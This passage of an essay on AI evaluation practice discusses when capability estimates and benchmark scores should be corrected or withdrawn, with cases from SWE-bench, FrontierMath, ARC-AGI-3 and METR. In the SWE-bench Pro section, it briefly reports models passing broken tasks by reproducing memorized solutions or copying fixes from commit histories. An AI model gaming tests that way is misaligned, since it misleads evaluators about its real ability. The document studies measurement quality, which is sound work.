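where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example with 1,000 tasks, and with no strong earlier beliefs, the probability that the model is above 50% rises from 3% after the first result to 74% if one relies on the second alone. If the evaluator thinks both results measure the same unchanged model, however, they should pool them. The pooled score is 49%, and the probability is only 19%. A judgement about whether anything changed therefore feeds into the answer about the threshold, even though neither test replaces the other.

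Applying the same formula to METR's 1.9, using logarithms and no strong earlier beliefs, gives a 37% probability that the factor is above 2. Earlier beliefs can change this a lot. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Someone who started from 1.3, and thought anything from about 0.9 to 1.9 possible, would end up with an estimate of 1.64 and about a 6% probability that the factor is above 2. METR's overall judgement, centred near 2, implies a probability close to 50%. Whether 6% or 50% is high enough to act on depends on how much harm false reassurance would do, which the calculation doesn't include.

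Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her reading is possible, but an index factor of 1.9 is not enough to confirm it. METR may have had stronger grounds, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it’s hard to say exactly how much".

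On 9 November Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to "observe or expect" a doubling. A measured factor below 2 would therefore not refute the declaration. A later slowdown might, but Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or by when, so it would be hard to tell when the forecast had failed.

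## When should a published estimate be corrected, superseded or withdrawn?

An evaluator should correct an estimate that contains an error, supersede one that was sound but now has a better or newer replacement, and withdraw one that nobody should rely on any longer. Readers should replace a corrected figure wherever they used it. They can still cite a superseded figure with its date, but they should drop any conclusion that rests on a withdrawn one.

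### What journals and statistical agencies do

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises academic journals on retracting (withdrawing) papers. *Retractions* (2010), from EASE, an association of science editors, summarises this advice. It says editors should consider retracting a paper if its findings are unreliable, whether through misconduct or honest error, or if it involves plagiarism, inappropriate duplication or unethical research. COPE advises that retraction is usually inappropriate if the main findings are still reliable and a correction could deal with the errors.

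Journals can also publish an expression of concern when a case is unresolved. Under recent COPE guidance, described in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an editor should issue one when the concerns are credible and serious enough to alert readers, but there is too little information to choose between correction and retraction. UKRIO, a British research-integrity body, adds that editors may also issue one when an investigation ends without a clear answer. An investigation of an AI capability estimate could end this way if the evaluator has lost the transcripts and the provider has retired the model.

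Statistical agencies revise most of their figures on a timetable. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, for example, normally publishes an advance estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, then a second and a third estimate as fuller data arrive. The advance estimate remains on record as the best figure available at the time. If an agency instead finds a mistake in its own calculation, it issues a correction outside the timetable and explains the cause.

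Most revised estimates in AI evaluation are more like GDP revisions than retractions, because they come from more tasks, better tools or newer models. But while all three GDP estimates describe the same quarter, a revised benchmark often measures a slightly different quantity. An evaluator who supersedes a score therefore also has to say whether the estimand changed.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

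OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw was tests that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

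The audit also found contamination, meaning models had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For comparison, the best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks.

Strict tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, dropping them would multiply every score by about 1.2 and leave the ranking unchanged. A score of 40% would become 48%, and the leading 80.9% would become 97%. But the audit covered only tasks that models tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions. Correcting scores based on this audit alone would therefore bias them upwards.

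OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too, on the grounds that the benchmark no longer worked at current levels of performance. It did not retract the scores already in print or publish rescored results. Dropping the benchmark instead of rescoring it seems reasonable, because regrading could repair the strict tests but not the contamination. However, it leaves readers with old scores whose errors nobody has measured.

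OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were also broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a human making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five software engineers per task found 249. OpenAI retracted its recommendation but again published no corrected scores.

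Readers can still work out part of the correction from the totals. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% (about 170 tasks) to 80.3% (587 tasks) in eight months. Removing 200 broken tasks leaves 531. Even if the later model passed all 200 broken tasks, it must also have passed 387 sound ones, or 73%. The earlier model passed at most 170 sound tasks, or 32%. The gain on sound tasks was at least 41 points, or 35 using the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, so the broken tasks can't account for most of the improvement.

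The same totals show that the later model passed at least 56 broken tasks, since it passed 587 tasks and only 531 were sound. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. The model may have passed others by guessing well or reproducing memorized solutions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Copying can inflate results on sound tasks too, and the bounds above do not allow for it.

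OpenAI used SWE-bench Pro but did not maintain it, so it could warn people and stop using the test but could not issue an official corrected version. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Its author reported the problem to the maintainers and got no reply.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath and publishes scores on it, so it could correct both the benchmark and the scores. On 11 May 2026 it put a warning on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid and promised updated scores after human review. The warning served as an expression of concern for 32 days.

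The corrected set came out on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. That is 147 of the original 350, matching the 42% that Epoch reported. The old version is still available through a link.

Epoch then published scores on the corrected set for some notable models, according to its posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch says it "backfilled" these scores, which could mean regrading old answers or running the models again. The remaining models have only their old scores, which readers can't compare with scores on the corrected set.

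Removing problems from a benchmark can change a model's score even if its answers stay the same. Epoch removed seven of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. A model that had solved ten of the remaining 43 and none of the seven removed would go from 20% to 23%.

Epoch handled its case better than the others did. It warned readers before it knew the full answer, gave a count of what changed, and kept the old version. The only thing missing from the changelog is which scores came from old answers and which from new runs.

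### ARC-AGI-3

The flaw in ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games discussed earlier, was in the scoring rule. A model's score on a level is the ratio of the human action count to the model's, squared. At launch in March 2026, the human count came from the second-best of about ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this let luck affect the score. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach, however well the player did afterwards.

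In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best human to the median human and raised the maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%. If the second-best human needed 10 actions, the median human 14 and the model 20, the model's score on that level would rise from 25% to 49% without any change in how it played.

The best published score rose from 0.37% to 0.50%, but the two scores are from different models. The table compares the launch scores in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* with those in the April revision of ARC Prize's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

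| Model | Launch score | Score in April revision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

GPT-5.4's score fell, which the new rule can't explain. The median player never uses fewer actions than the second-best, and the cap went up, so rescoring an unchanged run on unchanged games cannot lower its score. Something else must have changed, perhaps the runs, the private games or the rounding. All the April figures end in zero, which suggests rounding, but ordinary rounding would turn 0.26 into 0.3. The April paper does not say whether ARC Prize rescored stored runs or made new ones. It presents the new figures as the scores "at release" and leaves out the old ones.

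Gemini led Opus 4.6 by only 0.12 points at launch. A model can gain that much by finishing the first level of one five-level game as efficiently as the human baseline. This earns one fifteenth of that game's score, which is then averaged over the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize's main claim, that frontier models scored below 1% on games that people can solve, still clearly holds after the revision. But anyone who wrote in March that Gemini led the benchmark now has a source that appears to contradict them.

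ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the new rule to 14 April and lists new versions of fifteen games. All fifteen games are public, so the new versions do not by themselves explain the changed scores on private games, but they matter to people who test their own agents on the public set. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns that comparisons of scores from before and after that date mix agent quality with changes in the games and the scoring.

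A new rule can also change what a familiar score means. ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means the AI matched or beat the median human on every level, but this need not be true now that a level can score above 100%. A model could score 80% on the first level of a five-level game and 115% on the other four. Its average would be 113%, which the scoring rule cuts to 100% for the game, even though it fell short of the median human on the first level. The choice of human baseline also affects the score. In September, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Against the second-best human, the baseline used in March, the same run would probably have scored lower.

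### Why rescoring stored runs is the cleanest comparison

When an evaluator regrades stored runs, as in the earlier case of the faulty grader, any difference in the estimate must come from the scoring. New runs also vary by chance, and the model may have changed.

Suppose a repaired grader turns 10 failures into passes on a 500-task benchmark. Rescoring shows that the bug lowered the score by exactly 2 points. If the evaluator reruns the model instead, the random variation in its answers enters twice, once for each run. With a variance of 0.1 per answer, which is what a task has when the model solves it about 89% of the time, the standard error of the difference is

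$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1+0.1}{500}} = 2 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% margin is then almost 4 points either way, twice the size of the correction, so the score could easily stay the same or fall in the rerun even though the repair should have raised it.

Rescoring also works after a model's provider has withdrawn it, and it usually costs little. It can't repair every fault, as the ones that OpenAI and Epoch found illustrate:

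| Fault | What stored runs allow | When new runs are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct solutions | Repair the tests and regrade | Never, if the solutions are on file |
| Tests accept incomplete solutions | Tighten the tests and regrade | Never, if the solutions are on file |
| The answer key is wrong | Correct the key and regrade | Never, if the answers are on file |
| The prompt misleads or omits a requirement | Drop the task and recalculate | If the evaluator rewrites the task and keeps it |
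| The model saw solutions in training | Drop the tasks known to be affected | If too few clean tasks remain |

A misleading prompt is different because the stored answer responds to the wrong question, so we can't tell from it how the model would have responded to a better prompt.

A stored run also can't show what would have happened if the evaluator hadn't stopped it. ARC Prize ends a model's attempt at a level after five times the median human's number of actions. If the median later rose, some old runs would have ended too early. The loss is small here, because a model that finishes at the limit earns only one twenty-fifth of the level's score. In a test that gives full marks for any success, an early stop could matter much more.

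When new runs are unavoidable, the evaluator can rescore the old runs before rerunning the model. Rescoring isolates the effect of the scoring fault, and rerunning shows the effect of everything else that changed. If ARC Prize had published both results, readers would know why GPT-5.4's score fell.

### Three positions on when to act

Some evaluators would correct every error they can demonstrate, however small. The best reason is that they can't foresee how others will use a number. An error too small to affect the original conclusion may matter to someone who fits a trend through twenty scores, especially if all twenty err in the same direction. For instance, the regularization mistake in METR's time horizons was well within the confidence intervals but changed the trend by weeks. A rule to correct everything also removes the temptation to call an embarrassing error immaterial.

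A second view is that evaluators should act only when a conclusion changes. Readers rely mostly on conclusions, and every new version breaks some comparisons with the previous one. A log full of trivial changes can also hide the one that matters. COPE's advice not to retract a paper whose main findings are still reliable fits this view, although COPE still expects a correction in such cases. However, this approach lets the evaluator decide which conclusion counts. ARC Prize could truthfully say that its core claim had not changed, even though the leading model was now a different one.

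The third position holds that an evaluator should withdraw a claim that a model is safe on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a claim that the model is dangerous. A false warning tends to prompt more tests, which may expose the mistake, but a false reassurance tends to stop people looking, so the mistake can last until somebody gets hurt.

A small calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a report says that a model can't carry out a certain attack. Let $p$ be the probability, given all the evidence so far, that the report is wrong. Keeping a false reassurance costs $C_R$ and withdrawing a true one costs $C_F$. The expected cost of keeping the claim is $pC_R$, and the expected cost of withdrawing it is $(1-p)C_F$. Withdrawal is cheaper when

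$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F+C_R}.$$

If keeping a wrong claim would do as much harm as withdrawing a correct one, the evaluator should withdraw the claim once it is more likely wrong than right. If a false reassurance does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the evaluator should withdraw a reassuring claim once the probability that it is wrong exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%, but keep a warning until it is at least 95.2% likely to be wrong.

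Now suppose the report initially had a 2% chance of being wrong, and an outside team announces that the model has carried out the attack, but nobody has checked the transcript. If such an announcement is ten times as likely when the model has the capability as when it doesn't, the odds that the report is wrong go from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17%. The evaluator could also publish an interim warning and check the transcript. The table is based on the assumption that checking incurs a loss of 0.2 units, settles the question, and leaves readers exposed to a tenth of the loss from a false reassurance in the meantime.

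| Action | Expected cost if a false reassurance costs 20 | Expected cost if it costs 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep the claim | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| Withdraw it now | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Warn readers and check | 0.54 | 0.22 |

A false alarm carries a loss of 1 unit in both columns. When the losses are unequal, keeping the claim is by far the worst choice, even though the claim has an 83% chance of being right. The interim warning has the lowest expected loss because it avoids most of the harm without giving up the claim. When the losses are equal, the evaluator does best to keep the claim and wait for stronger evidence.

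These figures for harm are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely, but the decision often doesn't depend on the exact ratio. At a probability of 17%, immediate withdrawal is better than keeping the claim if a false reassurance does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. The earlier estimates of the chance that Anthropic's research had sped up by more than a factor of two were 6% and 37%, depending on prior beliefs. Both are high enough to justify withdrawing a reassurance that it had not if the ratio is 20, but only 37% is high enough if the ratio is 5.

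The best objection to the third position is that it sets no minimum probability of error for withdrawing a finding. Someone who thinks a false reassurance is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken withdrawal would withdraw a safety finding that had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and hardly any finding could meet that standard. Weak evidence is also easy to produce, so a rival or critic could get a sound report withdrawn with an unchecked claim. Evaluators can limit this by deciding, before the new evidence arrives, roughly how much worse a false reassurance would be than a mistaken withdrawal. They can also ask for a transcript before going beyond an interim warning.

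Withdrawing a reassurance is also a smaller step than issuing a warning. An evaluator who withdraws "the model can't do this" needs to say only that the evidence no longer supports the claim. Treating the two steps separately makes a false alarm less harmful, because nobody has to announce a danger that may not exist.

The third position is strong when some mistakes do much more harm than others, but it concerns conclusions about safety. The first position is better for numbers, because a demonstrated scoring error leaves no uncertainty to weigh and is easy to correct if the runs were stored. The second position is right about how prominent a correction should be. A correction can go in a log unless it changes a conclusion, in which case it belongs at the top of the original report.

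### What to do when elicitation or the model changed

If the scoring was sound, the right action depends on what the evaluator changed between the two results and on what the first report claimed.

| What changed | Score under the stated protocol | Upper limit on the model's ability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation, same model, score above the limit | Stands | Overturned, if the success is genuine and within the effort the limit covers | Withdraw the limit and add the new score |
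| Better elicitation, same model, score below the limit | Stands | Stands, with more support | Add the new score |
| New model version, same elicitation | Stands as a record of the old version | Untested for the old version | Supersede the old score as the current figure |
| Both, with a bridging run | Stands | Depends on the old model's result under the new elicitation | Report the separate effects |
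| Both, with no bridging run | Stands | Undetermined | Publish both scores and say that the cause is unknown |
| Neither, and no fault in the scoring | Stands | Stands, unless a genuine success breaks it | Pool the results after checking the served model |

ARC Prize labelled GPT-6 Astra's scores under two harnesses separately, which shows how to add a score without replacing the old one. It also reported that the lower score cost $26,000 and the higher one $19,000, so the better result did not come from spending more.

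The release of a new model version is a reason to supersede the old estimate as a description of the current product. The old score still describes the earlier version, which people may still be using, and it remains a data point for measuring trends. An evaluator who deletes the score, or overwrites it under the same product name, loses that information.

The hardest case is a change of model and elicitation with no bridging run. The evaluator may feel pressure to pick a cause, and the developer of the new model has an obvious favourite. An honest notice leaves the question open. For the earlier example with scores of 30% and 55%, it might read:

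In May, Model A scored 30% with the old scaffold. In October, Model B scored 55% with the new one. No run tested Model A with the new scaffold or Model B with the old one, so we can't tell how much of the 25-point rise came from the model and how much from the scaffold. The May score remains valid for its setup. The October result does not test the May report's upper limit on Model A.

A linking run can be simple. Before publishing its own SWE-bench Pro results, the Center for AI Safety ran OpenAI's Codex tool inside its own test system and reproduced the GPT-5.4 scores OpenAI had reported, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A match on one model makes a large hidden difference between the two systems less likely, but it does not prove that they agree for every model.

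### What a revision notice should contain

COPE's requirements for retraction notices also suit capability estimates. The notice should link to the original, identify it clearly, appear promptly, be free to read, and state who is retracting it and why. It should also say clearly that it is a retraction, so that readers don't mistake it for a minor correction. The medical editors' guidance in ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* adds that an expression of concern or a retraction needs a prominent label and shouldn't simply be a letter to the editor. For a capability estimate, the equivalent of that letter is probably a social media post.

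An AI evaluator needs to add some details about the measurement:

- whether the notice is a correction, a supersession, a withdrawal or an interim warning;
- the old and new values for every affected model, with their intervals;
- the size of the change, with its own interval if the evaluator made new runs;
- the cause, how the evaluator found it, and whether other results could have the same fault;
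- which runs the evaluator rescored, which it repeated and which it left alone;
- the versions of the model, tasks, scaffold and scoring rule on each side;
- which published claims change and which still stand;
- where to find the old version, the data and the code.

Each version of a published estimate needs exact definitions. The April paper on ARC-AGI-3 gives 115% as the highest possible score for a level, but its formula caps the efficiency ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. Anyone trying to reproduce the scores from the paper can't tell which maximum to use.

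METR does much of this well on its time horizons page. The entry for 3 March 2026 in its update log reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The page keeps the old TH1 series beside TH1.1 under a separate label and links to the analysis code and raw data, so readers can check the correction themselves. In May, METR added a notice about measurements above 16 hours, which is also useful because it limits what people can claim from numbers that METR has not withdrawn.

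The log entry for the correction does not give the size or direction of the error, or the affected models. Later that month, METR published a research note with those details, the cause of the error, and a plot of every model's old and new horizons. Readers need both documents to understand the change. The log has no entry for the January move from TH1 to TH1.1, although that move changed the estimated doubling time by more than a month.

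Evaluators can also leave old figures on pages they forget to check. As of May 2026, the FAQ on METR's page gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. That is close to its TH1 value, but the January estimate on TH1.1 was 3 hours 34 minutes. Either figure is acceptable with a label, but a reader of the FAQ would take the older one to be current. Before closing a revision, an evaluator should search its pages for the old number and either update each use or add the version and date.
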